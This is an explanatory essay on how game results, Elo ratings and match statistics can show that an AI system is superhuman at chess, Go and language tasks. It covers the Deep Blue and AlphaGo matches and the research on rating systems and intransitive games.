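# How match results establish superhuman performance, in games and in language tasks

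## What a match result shows, and why no judge is needed

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, superhuman performance means doing a stated task, under stated conditions, better than the best humans. Programs reached that level in chess and later in Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and compete for territory. It is harder to establish whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, have reached it at any of the work people give them. If a system is better than everyone at a task, nobody is well placed to say which of its choices are good, so how can anyone know that it is better?

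In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict either player's next move, he would look for the best move he could find himself, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that the game will end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. This prediction is vague because chess allows an enormous number of such positions, but the result can prove it wrong, and anyone who knows the rules can check. He compares it to riding to the airport with a friend through a strange city, where the passenger can't predict any of the turns but still knows where the car will end up.

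A player who keeps winning while his opponent, Mr. G, tries to make the game end differently has shown that he can overcome resistance. For games, this answers an objection from one reader of *Belief in Intelligence*, who replied that everybody knows a pinball will drop into the hole, even though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers and gravity isn't intelligent. The ball's fall is predictable too, but it doesn't show an ability to overcome an opponent.

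Games don't need a judge because they have a win condition, a rule that determines who won without anyone rating the quality of the play. A spectator who understands none of the moves can read the result off the scoreboard. An essay competition has no such rule, so it needs a judge, a person or model whose opinion of quality decides the result.

A judge can also rank players in the wrong order. In 2017 Google's DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares it with a second network of the same design that was trained to predict the moves of strong human players. The second network picked the human's move in 60.4 percent of test positions, a record at the time. AlphaGo Zero matched the human moves less often, but it was beating the second network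 within 24 hours of starting to train. A judge who scored the two programs by how often they found the expert move would have ranked the weaker one higher.

### A rule that a program can apply

The win condition has to be exact, but the usual way of scoring Go relies on some judgement. Players capture stones by surrounding them, and the side that holds more of the board at the end wins. People usually stop before the very end, when both players can see where the borders will run, and remove the "dead" stones, which are still on the board but cannot escape capture. Calling a stone dead is a judgement about how play would have continued, though experienced players seldom disagree about it. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, and its early games could stop at any point, with gaps still in the borders. Silver and colleagues point out that human scoring, whether Chinese, Japanese or Korean,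 is not well defined if a game ends before the players have settled the boundaries.

They trained the program under the Tromp–Taylor rules instead. John Tromp and Bill Taylor wrote these as ten short statements, which Tromp publishes on his page *The game of Go*. The game ends after two passes in a row. Each player scores one point for every intersection her stones occupy and one for every empty intersection that reaches only her colour. An empty intersection reaches a colour if a chain of neighbouring empty intersections leads from it to a stone of that colour. The higher score wins. If a game on a 5×5 board ends with Black occupying 11 intersections and surrounding 4, White occupying 7 and surrounding 1, and two empty intersections reaching both colours, Black wins by 15 to 8. Every stone on the board counts, so a player who thinks an opposing stone is dead has to capture it. The extra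 moves do not lower her score, because an intersection in her own territory counts the same whether it is full or empty.

*The game of Go* lets players save time by agreeing on which stones to remove. Taylor keeps that option out of the core rules, which in his view contain exactly what a computer or a game theorist needs to know. Go programmers often use a variant that bans suicide (a move that kills one's own stones), according to *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a University of Alberta handout.

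Training still involved a little judgement. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that it rated as clearly lost, and such a rating can be wrong. Silver and colleagues therefore played one in ten self-play games to the end, and set the resignation threshold to keep mistaken resignations, those in games the program could still have won, below 5 percent. For tournament and evaluation games, they went back to Chinese scoring.

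### Better than which humans?

A scoring rule determines who won a match, but how much the win shows depends on the opponent. "Superhuman" can mean better than the average person, better than the best individual, or better than the best team of people with their tools. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the path from human-level to far stronger AI, raises the question "compared to which humans?" but leaves the detailed discussion to others. It uses the median human as its standard for human-level AI, and it also counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaGo Zero, as superhuman in a single domain.

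Published sources disagree about whether AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, was superhuman. Silver and colleagues call it the first superhuman Go program. A table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), based on levels that Morris and colleagues proposed, reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform every human. It puts AlphaGo one level lower, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, beside IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Below, "superhuman" means better than the best individual humans. Weaker claims, about the average person or most experts, are labeled as weaker.

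A claim that an AI system beats teams of humans means nothing until it lists the tools the teams may use. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines superintelligence by such a claim. The system must beat groups of experts, working under identical constraints, in every family of tasks the evaluators try. It must also win by a clear margin, computed as the average difference in quality divided by the standard error of that difference, with 2 as an example threshold. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) asks for intellectual feats beyond any collection of humans. The list of tools matters because, as *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) argues, if a notebook or a spare board counts as part of a player's mind, a Go program can count too. The same algorithm might then choose every move for both sides of a "human versus AI" match.

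### Five conditions

A contest can show superhuman performance without a judge if it meets five conditions:

1. A rule or an event fixes the winner.
2. Both sides face the same task on agreed terms.
3. The best humans take part and try to win.
4. There are enough independent games to rule out luck.
5. Winning is the thing one wants to know about.

Chess and Go easily meet the first condition because they are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. In other settings, the condition can fail without anyone noticing. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges that the meaning of "superhuman" is not always clear outside zero-sum games, and its definition relies on human experts to judge whether a system's strategy is below average. Sometimes an event can settle a question in place of a rule. For example, two people who disagree about whether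 it will rain tomorrow can wait and see.

Agreed terms are easier to achieve than equal terms. Canaan and colleagues list seven respects in which a match between a person and a machine can be unfair: what each side sees, how it acts, how much it has practised, what others have taught it, its computing power, its emotions and its common sense. They conclude that only a machine equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete fairly on all of them. This is a strong argument about whether a win at a game demonstrates human-level intelligence, but a claim about one game under stated conditions does not require fairness in all seven respects. If a champion accepts the terms and loses, the machine has beaten the champion at that game on those terms, even if it had an advantage such as never getting tired.

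Scores on language benchmarks used to be weaker evidence than a match result. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. The best systems outscored the human baseline on six of them. But on almost every task, the systems had answered the full test set and the humans only a sample, in one case about 3 percent of the items. Most of the humans were crowdworkers, paid $3.60 an hour on one reading task, whereas Deep Blue had to play Kasparov, the world chess champion. The scores were therefore not evidence that the systems were superhuman or that people were still better.

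For a match result to be convincing, the champion must also want to win, and the public must believe it. Kasparov recalled playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985. He beat them all, but at one point he was getting into trouble against a model that carried his name. He realised that even if he drew, people would say he had thrown the game.

A player can also win by luck. To guard against this while training AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues replaced the current version of the network only if a new version won more than 55 percent of 400 games against it.

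The fifth condition concerns what people infer from a result. Canaan and colleagues repeat the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that humans are prone to infer competence from performance. People expect the world's best Go player to cope with a board of another size, or to play passable chess, but most game programs of the time could do neither without further training. People can make the same mistake with exams. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored well on the American bar exam, but *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that this does not mean it could practise law as well as a human. A good score is a sign of legal ability in people only because the two tend to go together in humans.

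### When a rater decides

Work on language models relies heavily on judges. In a common form of training, people choose the better of two answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Many tests of finished models also depend on somebody's preference between two answers. A spectator at a Go match only has to read the score, but a rater has to judge the quality of the answers and may be unable to recognise work better than their own.

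How tight that limit is depends on the task. People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. Many people who cannot write a good joke know one when they hear it, and a student can check a proof that took a mathematician years to find. But a beginner cannot tell which of two professional Go moves is better, and a program trained on the beginner's choices would learn to play moves that look good to beginners. Silver and colleagues warn of a related problem with copying experts, which is that expert data may impose a ceiling on systems that learn to imitate it.

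Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) observe in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that researchers who test a model by treating human labels as the truth assume that the humans are better than the model. The model loses marks whenever it is right and the annotators are wrong. Yet the paper also shows that imperfect labels can sometimes be used, with two bounds, to prove that a model is better than the people who wrote them, at least in classification tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative.

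Two annotators who are both right must agree, so the rate at which annotators agree limits how often they can be right. If the members of a large group agree with one another on 81 percent of items, the average member is right on at most about 90 percent, the square root of 0.81. This assumes that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. Under a further assumption, a model is right at least as often as it agrees with the annotators' combined label, such as their majority vote. A model that agrees with the majority on 93 percent of items would then be more accurate than the average annotator, although nobody ever saw the true answers. Using this method, Xu and colleagues found that several existing models for judging sentiment and for drawing inferences from text were probably more accurate than the average annotator.

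The result depends heavily on the further assumption that, when the majority label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the majority's mistake. A model that learned from the same kind of annotator may have learned the mistake too, in which case the lower bound no longer holds. Even a sound certificate shows only that the model is superhuman in the weakest sense, meaning better than the average annotator. The best annotator in the group might still be better than the model.

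## Elo ratings and how many games prove a difference

Competitive games can place everyone, from beginner to champion, on a single scale based only on wins, losses and draws, which allows comparison with the best player as well as the average one. The best-known scale is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo developed for chess around 1960. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score against each other.

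### From a rating gap to an expected score

A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player's expected score is the average number of points per game that the ratings predict. If her rating is d points above her opponent's, it is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50 percent. A lead of 100 points raises the expected score to 64 percent, a lead of 200 to 76 percent, and a lead of 400 to 91 percent. In a game without draws, the expected score is the chance of winning.

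After a game, both ratings change according to the rule

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

where S is the player's actual score and K sets the size of the step. One player gains exactly what the other loses. K is a convention, often 16 for advanced players and 32 for weaker or provisional ones, according to *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026). With K at 16, a player who is 200 points ahead gains about 4 points for a win, loses about 4 for a draw and loses about 12 for a defeat. If she really does win 76 percent of her games, the gains and losses cancel out. If she is better than that, her rating climbs until the predictions match her results.

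The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each competitor has one strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, A wins with probability a/(a + b). Setting each strength to 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating, turns this into the Elo formula. The rating gap therefore determines the odds. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1.

Many users treat the update rule as a rule of thumb, but it is also a standard statistical method for finding the ratings that make the observed results most probable, as Szczecinski (2026) shows in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*. After a win, raising a player's rating slightly increases the log of the probability of that result at a rate proportional to 1 − E. After a loss, lowering the player's rating increases it at a rate proportional to E. The Elo rule changes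 the rating in proportion to these same rates. The match is exact only for the logistic curve in the formula above. Elo first used the similar curve of the normal distribution, but Szczecinski considers the difference unimportant in practice.

A rating is an estimate with some error. A large K lets ratings follow a player's improvement quickly but also makes them noisier. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's men's football ranking, which uses an Elo-type rule, and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not yet settled. He also found that noisy ratings need rescaling before anyone uses them to predict results.

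### Only gaps count, and only within a pool

Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, makes the more general point that results determine ratings only up to a shift and a change of scale. The 400 in the formula, which sets the scale, is also a convention.

A rating of 2,500 is meaningful only within its rating pool, the set of players linked by games whose ratings can be compared. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) describes ratings of 2,500 and higher as typical of world-class players. On the chess website Lichess, a rating of 2,500 puts a player at the 99.6th percentile of the site's users, as Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. These ratings belong to different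 pools, so the same number may not indicate the same strength.

If two groups never play each other, games within each group cannot show which group is stronger. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that long-run Elo ratings have a unique solution only if a chain of games connects every player to every other. A few games between the groups are enough to complete the chain, but any error in those games shifts every comparison between the groups. A rating based only on games among programs can be very precise without showing how any of them compares with humans.

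The usual remedy is to anchor the rating scale by including players whose ratings are already known. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) had an unusually good anchor for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones gave perfect play a rating of zero and measured his own programs against it. Nobody has a perfect player for full-sized chess or Go, so ratings in those games can't be anchored to perfect play.

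### What a short match can prove

AlphaGo's best-known results against professionals are 4–1, 3–0 and 60–0, and they are very different as statistics.

Suppose two players are equally strong, there are no draws, and each game is a fair coin flip. Five games then have 32 equally likely sequences of results. A given player wins all five games in one sequence and exactly four in five others, so she wins 4–1 or better with probability 6/32, or about 19 percent. She wins a three-game match 3–0 with probability 1/8. If a win by either player would have been equally impressive, both probabilities double.

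A confidence interval gives the range of win rates that could plausibly have produced a result. The exact 95 percent interval excludes win rates so low that a result at least as good as the observed one would happen less than 2.5 percent of the time, and win rates so high that a result at least as bad would be that rare. For three wins in three games, the lower limit is the win rate p at which p³ = 0.025, which is about 29 percent.

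| Score | Chance of doing at least this well against an equal | 95% interval for the win rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 12.5% | 29% to 100% | 150 points weaker, up to no limit |
| 4–1 | 18.75% | 28% to 99.5% | 160 points weaker to 920 stronger |
| 60–0 | about 1 in 10^18 | 94% to 100% | at least 480 points stronger |

A player who would lose seven games in ten can win a match 3–0 or 4–1 without very unusual luck. The score of such a short match can't rule out luck on its own. It can still persuade people who already have other reasons to think the winner is stronger, but much of their confidence then comes from those other reasons.

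The shortest match that can put the lower limit above 50 percent is six games, and the player must win them all. In a ten-game match she needs a score of at least 9–1, and in a hundred-game match at least 61–39. The number of games to plan for depends on the real difference in strength. For about an 80 percent chance of passing this test, a player who is really 400 points stronger needs nine games, one who is 200 points stronger needs about 30, and one who is 100 points stronger needs a little over 100. A 20-point advantage takes around 2,400 games, which is easy to arrange between programs but not feasible with a human champion.

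In AlphaGo Zero's training, each new version had to win 55 percent of 400 games against the current one to pass its trial. That threshold corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points, but a new version that was no better than the current one would have passed only about one trial in fifty.

A clean sweep gives only a minimum for the rating gap. The 60–0 score puts the gap at 480 Elo points or more, but its actual size can't be measured unless the weaker side wins or draws some games.

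### When the games are not independent

These intervals assume that the chance of winning is the same in every game and that one game's result doesn't affect the next, but either assumption can be false.

The number of games in a test of programs means little unless the games differ. If neither side varies its play, the same game can happen again and again. Suppose that a 60–0 result consisted of six different games, each played ten times. It would provide only as much evidence as a 6–0 result. The lower limit for the win rate would fall from 94 percent to 54 percent, and the rating gap that the result supports would shrink from 480 points to about 28.

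Human players have good and bad spells. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston, 2022) examined 123 million Lichess games by nearly a million people and compared each player's winning and losing streaks with those in a shuffled version of the same record. Winning streaks were longer in the real records, and losing streaks were typically longer still. Some of this could reflect players getting better or worse over the years, because shuffling removes those trends too. But if a champion is in poor form all week, a five-game match that week provides less evidence of their strength than five games spread over a year.

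A human may also discover a weakness in the program halfway through a match and use it again in the next game, and a program that cannot learn during the match cannot respond. The early games are then a poor guide to the later ones.

The chance of winning also changes with who moves first, so a fair test lets both sides take each colour equally often. Jones, for example, played 1,024 games between each pair of Hex programs, with each program moving first in half of them. When a series includes many different opponents, the interval describes the result against the average opponent and may be a poor guide to the result against the strongest one.

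### What a draw is worth

Modern Go matches rarely produce draws, because the compensation White gets for moving second usually includes half a point. In chess, draws are common and each counts as half a point, so different records can produce the same score. A player with an expected score of 76 percent might win 76 games in a hundred and lose 24, or win 52 and draw 48. Both records count the same toward an Elo rating.

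Draws also make the total score less variable. If two equal players draw half their games, the typical spread in the match score is about 30 percent smaller than if every game had a winner. The intervals above assume that every game is won or lost, so they don't apply directly to matches with draws.

If a chess program played a hundred games against the world champion, winning six and drawing the rest, it would score 53 percent, a lead of only 21 Elo points. But an equal player would win all six decisive games only once in 64 attempts, so the program is probably better. It would be superhuman in the strict sense, though by a margin that hardly matters in any single game. Reports of match results should therefore give wins, draws and losses separately, because a rating gap alone can make a consistent advantage look negligible.

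In correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move, Elo-type ratings had stagnated among the elite because drawn games moved them so little. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* examined 149,731 games between players exactly 50 points apart, and modelled how the chance of a draw depends on how strong the two players are. One remedy is the Davidson extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) used it alongside Elo to compare AI agents.

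### Rock, paper, scissors

The Elo formula gives each player a single number, which requires two assumptions about the game. The first is transitivity, which means that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. The second is additivity, which means that rating gaps add up. If A beats B and B beats C 64 percent of the time each, both gaps are 100 points, so A is rated 200 points above C and should beat C 76 percent of the time. Additivity is the stronger assumption, because if A beat C only 60 percent of the time, that would violate additivity but not transitivity.

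Elo ratings can have no predictive power when each player reliably beats one opponent and loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one player always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half of her games, so all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict a 50 percent chance in every game, although anyone who knows the players can name every winner in advance. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) use this example to show the problem in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*.

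They also point out that copies of a losing player can inflate the winner's rating. Suppose that paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, each 75 percent of the time. The three ratings are equal. Now add a second, identical scissors player. Rock has one more opponent it usually beats and paper has one more it usually loses to, so rock ends up about 88 points above paper, although neither has improved. The ratings now imply that rock has a 62 percent chance of beating paper, but the real chance is 25 percent.

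The schedule of games can have the same effect. Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever results are not additive, at least two ways of choosing who plays whom lead to different final ratings. In the game above, if rock and paper never meet, rock settles 191 points above scissors, and scissors 191 points above paper. Rock is then rated 382 points above paper, even though rock would usually lose to paper. If rock and scissors never meet instead, the order is different again.

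Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle like this among real Go programs. In a set of published results, one version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which suggests moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70 percent of games, the policy version beat Zen, a rival program, in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60 percent of games. The Elo ratings wrongly predicted that the policy version would win most of its games against the value version, and that the value version would win most of its games against Zen.

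Multidimensional Elo, one of two alternatives proposed by Balduzzi and colleagues, gives each player the usual rating plus extra numbers that describe which opponents the player does unexpectedly well or badly against. With two extra numbers, it picked the right favourite in all three pairings. Across eight Go programs, it cut the overall error in the table of win rates from 0.85 to 0.35, although log loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions, fell only from 1.41 to 1.27. These results are weaker support than they seem, because the comparison was with the table of results itself, and a model with three numbers per program can fit such a table more closely than a model with one.

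Their other proposal, Nash averaging, deals with the copies. Suppose two people each pick a player from the pool to represent them. There is a best mixture of picks, one that no other choice can beat on average. Each player's score is her average result against that mixture. If someone adds a copy of a player, the two copies share the original's weight in the mixture, so nobody's score changes. The method can weight tasks in the same way, so that adding many easy ones makes no difference. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to programs that play Atari video games, human performance tied with the best programs. They took this as a sign that programs did not yet outperform humans. The choice of average can therefore decide whether a set of scores counts as superhuman.

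### Where the cycles are

A rock-paper-scissors cycle among the strongest players would be a serious problem for any claim about which is best, but a cycle among beginners would matter much less. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that cycles are most common in the middle of the skill range, among fairly weak strategies, and become rarer towards the strongest. It pictures a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling.

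As part of their argument, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each of which beats the next. Each player starts by placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number. Each then reads the other's number and looks up in a shared table who is supposed to lose, and that player resigns. The 180 points on each half can be filled in enough different orders to encode about 1,000 bits. No human would play like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that these strategies would be very weak. The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not at what level of play they stop.

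Czarnecki and colleagues relied on experiments with nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. For most of the games, they produced about 1,000 players by running search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, including some that tried to lose. Every player played every other. The researchers then found the mixture of players that no one could beat on average, set its members aside as the top group, and repeated this with the remaining players. The groups were largest in the middle of the ranking and small at the top and bottom. The top group in 3×3 Go still had more than one member, so some variety in style remained useful at the highest level.

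*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted three-way cycles in real-world chess and found the same shape. If this shape holds for full-sized games in general, single-number ratings are most reliable among the strongest players, where claims of superhuman performance rely on them. The evidence is still partial. The search programs are only a sample of the possible ways to play, and the three-way cycle with Zen shows that cycles still occurred among the Go programs of 2016.

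Cycles also occur among elite humans. In professional tennis, Rafael Nadal had the better record against Roger Federer, Federer against Nikolay Davydenko, and Davydenko against Nadal. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) uses these three players as its example of a cycle that a single rating per player cannot represent.

### How Elo can rank the wrong player first

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo ranks players in the wrong order even in some transitive games, which have no cycles.

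Their counterexample has three players, Ann, Bea and Cat. Ann beats both Bea and Cat 55 percent of the time, and Bea beats Cat 95 percent of the time. Ann is the best player because she has the advantage over both of the others. But if all pairs play equally often, Bea wins more games than Ann because she almost never loses to Cat. Bea's Elo rating is then about 77 points above Ann's, which implies a 61 percent chance of beating Ann, although her actual chance is 45 percent.

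A program that never drops points against weak players could get a higher rating than a champion who would narrowly beat it head to head. So a rating from a mixed pool of players cannot replace games against the best human as evidence that a program is better than that person.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. For a transitive game, the log of A's odds of beating B is

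v_A × v_B × (u_A − u_B)

If every v equals 1, the model is ordinary Elo. A player with a high v reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. Ann would have the highest strength but much lower consistency than Bea. The general form of the model, called the disc decomposition, can also represent a purely cyclic game, and it can combine several pairs of numbers for games that mix the two patterns.

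To test the new model, they hid 20 percent of the entries in tables of win rates and predicted them with both plain Elo and the new model. On a table that followed the Elo formula exactly, both were practically perfect. On a purely cyclic table, Elo's typical error was about 28 percentage points, while the new model's was close to zero. On a table halfway between the two, the new model with one pair of numbers per player had a typical error of 18 points, compared with 19 for Elo. With two pairs per player, the error fell to about 5 points.

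Bertrand and colleagues applied the new model to 4.7 million human games between strong Lichess players and 1.7 million human tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which armies can counter one another. Among pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the fitted pattern was fully transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The model could predict StarCraft results better than Elo, but the improvement was smaller than on the tables that computer players had generated, and the model needed a penalty to stop it from fitting noise.

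### Why the simple rating survives

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) first tested whether the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies Elo, was true for eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft. If the model is true, a player's strength captures everything about her that is relevant to her next result, so adding ratings from a separate batch of games shouldn't improve the predictions. It did improve them, and they rejected the model on all eight sets. But some of the sets have hundreds of thousands of players, which lets the test detect very small departures from the model, so a rejection doesn't mean that the ratings are badly wrong.

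The predictions were the more useful check. Tang and colleagues scored each system by log loss. Lower is better, and always predicting 50 percent gives 0.693. In tennis, Elo scored 0.624, a multidimensional version scored 0.637, and using only each pair's past record against each other scored 0.682. In StarCraft, where cycles should matter most, Elo still beat the multidimensional version, by 0.571 to 0.583. In chess and Go, the multidimensional version did slightly better than plain Elo, but TrueSkill, another system with a single strength per player, beat both. The tennis model built to capture cycles had almost the same overall accuracy as a weighted form of Elo.

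Their explanation is that most players have too few games. A model with more parameters can describe a game more accurately, but it predicts poorly until it has enough results to estimate them. Elo's errors from being too simple are smaller than the errors the more complicated models make from having too little data.

Elo can lose this advantage when each competitor has played many games. The data for the card game Hearthstone had only 27 competitors, with about 4,600 games each, and the multidimensional version did better than Elo, 0.685 to 0.690. Elo also did worse in simulations once players had enough games and the results didn't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Tests between programs tend to have many games per competitor, since a few programs can play each other thousands of times. Testers with that many results can also publish the full table of who beat whom, which would reveal a cycle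 that can't be seen in the ratings.

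## Matches against human champions, even and with handicaps

The matches that convinced people that computers had overtaken humans at chess and Go were mostly short, because human champions rarely agree to play more than a few games against a machine. How much each match proves depends on the opponent, the thinking time for both sides and the agreed terms.

### Deep Blue and the logs

In May 1997, Kasparov lost a six-game match to Deep Blue in New York. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves, which is normal for a serious tournament. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue won the second. The next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the last game to take the match 3½–2½.

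Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov is weak statistical evidence that it was the better player. Only three of the games had a winner, and a player only as strong as Kasparov would win at least two of those three half the time. Over the 1996 and 1997 matches together, Kasparov won four games and Deep Blue three, although the 1997 machine was stronger than the one he had beaten. The match did show that a computer could beat the world champion under tournament conditions.

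Nobody disputed the score of Kasparov's match against Deep Blue, but Kasparov complained that he couldn't be sure the machine had chosen all of its own moves. In the second game, it passed up a chance to win material and made a quiet move that looked to him like a human's. He later resigned that game in a position that analysts soon found he could probably have drawn. He asked for the logs of the machine's calculations, which IBM did not give him during the match but published later.

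Kasparov was unhappy with the terms of his 1997 match against Deep Blue. IBM's team included grandmasters and could study his whole career, while he had seen none of the new machine's games. The rules also let the team adjust the program between games. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine.

None of this is evidence of cheating, but the same complaint could come up in any match against a machine, because the result doesn't show who chose the moves. Spectators can check this only if they can see the logs or run the program themselves.

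### Predictions from the Fan Hui games

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European Go champion, who was ranked 2 dan on a professional scale that goes up to 9. They played in October 2015 at DeepMind's headquarters in London. Each side had one hour, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. A player in overtime lost a period only by taking more than 30 seconds on a move. AlphaGo won 5–0. Fan lost the first game by 2.5 points and resigned the other four.

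AlphaGo and Fan also played five informal games with no main time, only the 30-second periods, and AlphaGo won those 3–2. This made the total 8–2, a score that an equal player would match or beat about one time in 18. Perhaps AlphaGo benefited more than Fan from the extra time in the formal games, but five games are far too few to tell.

DeepMind kept the match secret until January 2016. Professionals then studied the games and judged AlphaGo by its moves. Lee Sedol, who was about to play it, thought it had reached the top amateur level but not the professional level, and that he could give it a head start of one or two stones. Ke Jie and Mi Yuting, two of China's best players, thought it was as strong as a candidate for professional status. Shi Yue, another leading Chinese player, thought it was already as good as a professional.

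Predictions for the match against Lee Sedol varied. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had mastered checkers, compared AlphaGo to an inexperienced child prodigy and expected Lee to win. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances. Lee Sedol predicted that he would win by a landslide.

Several of these experts rated AlphaGo below professional level just after it had beaten a professional 5–0. They had some reason to, since Fan ranked only 633rd in the world and reviewers had found errors in AlphaGo's play, especially in judging the board as a whole. But the program improved for another five months, so Lee may have been right about the October version even though he was wrong to expect an easy match in March.

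### Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Lee was one of the strongest players in the history of Go, with 18 international titles. Each side had two hours and then three periods of 60 seconds, and the prize for the winner was a million dollars. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

All five games between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol ended in resignation, so none required counting the score. A player can misjudge a position and resign wrongly, as Kasparov did against Deep Blue in 1997. But a resignation is still much better evidence than a spectator's opinion, because the player resigning has the strongest reason to play on. Lee resigned four games with a million dollars at stake, and he earned an extra $20,000 for the one game he won.

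Spectators had trouble following the play. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that from about halfway through the second game, AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was high, when professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. Most professionals would not have considered its 37th move in that game. Its 167th looked to commentators like a blatant mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

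The two sides also changed the terms during the match. The rules called for a random choice of colours in the fifth game, but Lee had just won with White and asked for Black, because he thought a win with Black would be worth more. Hassabis agreed. The change did not make the result less valid, since both sides accepted it before the game began.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a player close to the very top, 4–1 in slow games. This did not prove that AlphaGo was superhuman in the strict sense, because a 4–1 score can't rule out luck and the world's top-ranked player at the time was Ke Jie.

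### Sixty fast games and three slow ones

On 29 December 2016, an unknown player called Magister, soon renamed Master, began beating professionals on a Go server. Many people suspected a program because it played ten games a day and hardly rested. On 4 January, after the last game, Hassabis confirmed that it was a new version of AlphaGo. It had won all 60 games against 44 players, including most of the world's elite. It beat Ke Jie three times and South Korea's Park Jung-hwan five times. Its 57th win was against Shin Jin-seo, then 16, who resigned after 139 moves.

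The program won despite an unplanned handicap. In two of the games, Aja Huang, the DeepMind team member who entered its moves, accidentally played a different move from the one it had chosen.

In May 2017, the same version of AlphaGo played Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, with three hours for each side. Ke had been first in the world rankings since late 2014, and the winner's prize was $1.5 million. He lost the first game by half a point and resigned the other two. About an hour into the second game, Hassabis tweeted that Ke was playing perfectly, according to AlphaGo's evaluations. Ke resigned after 155 moves. At the same event, the program also beat a team of five leading professionals.

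| Opponent | Time for each side | AlphaGo's score | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, October 2015 | 1 hour, then 30 seconds a move | 5–0 | 4 resignations, 1 count |
| Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 2 hours, then 60 seconds a move | 4–1 | 5 resignations, one by AlphaGo |
| 44 professionals online, December 2016 to January 2017 | mostly 20 or 30 seconds a move | 60–0 | 45 resignations, 14 counts, 1 on time |
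| Ke Jie, May 2017 | 3 hours, then 60 seconds a move | 3–0 | 2 resignations, 1 count |

In 56 of these 73 games, one side conceded.

The online series practically rules out luck, and it had too many opponents for one player's bad week to explain the result. The speed of the games weakens the evidence, because a human with 20 seconds for each move makes mistakes that he would avoid with two hours, and fast games tend to favour programs. The stakes were also low. The main prize was a bounty of 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, which the Chinese professional Gu Li promised to the first person to beat Master.

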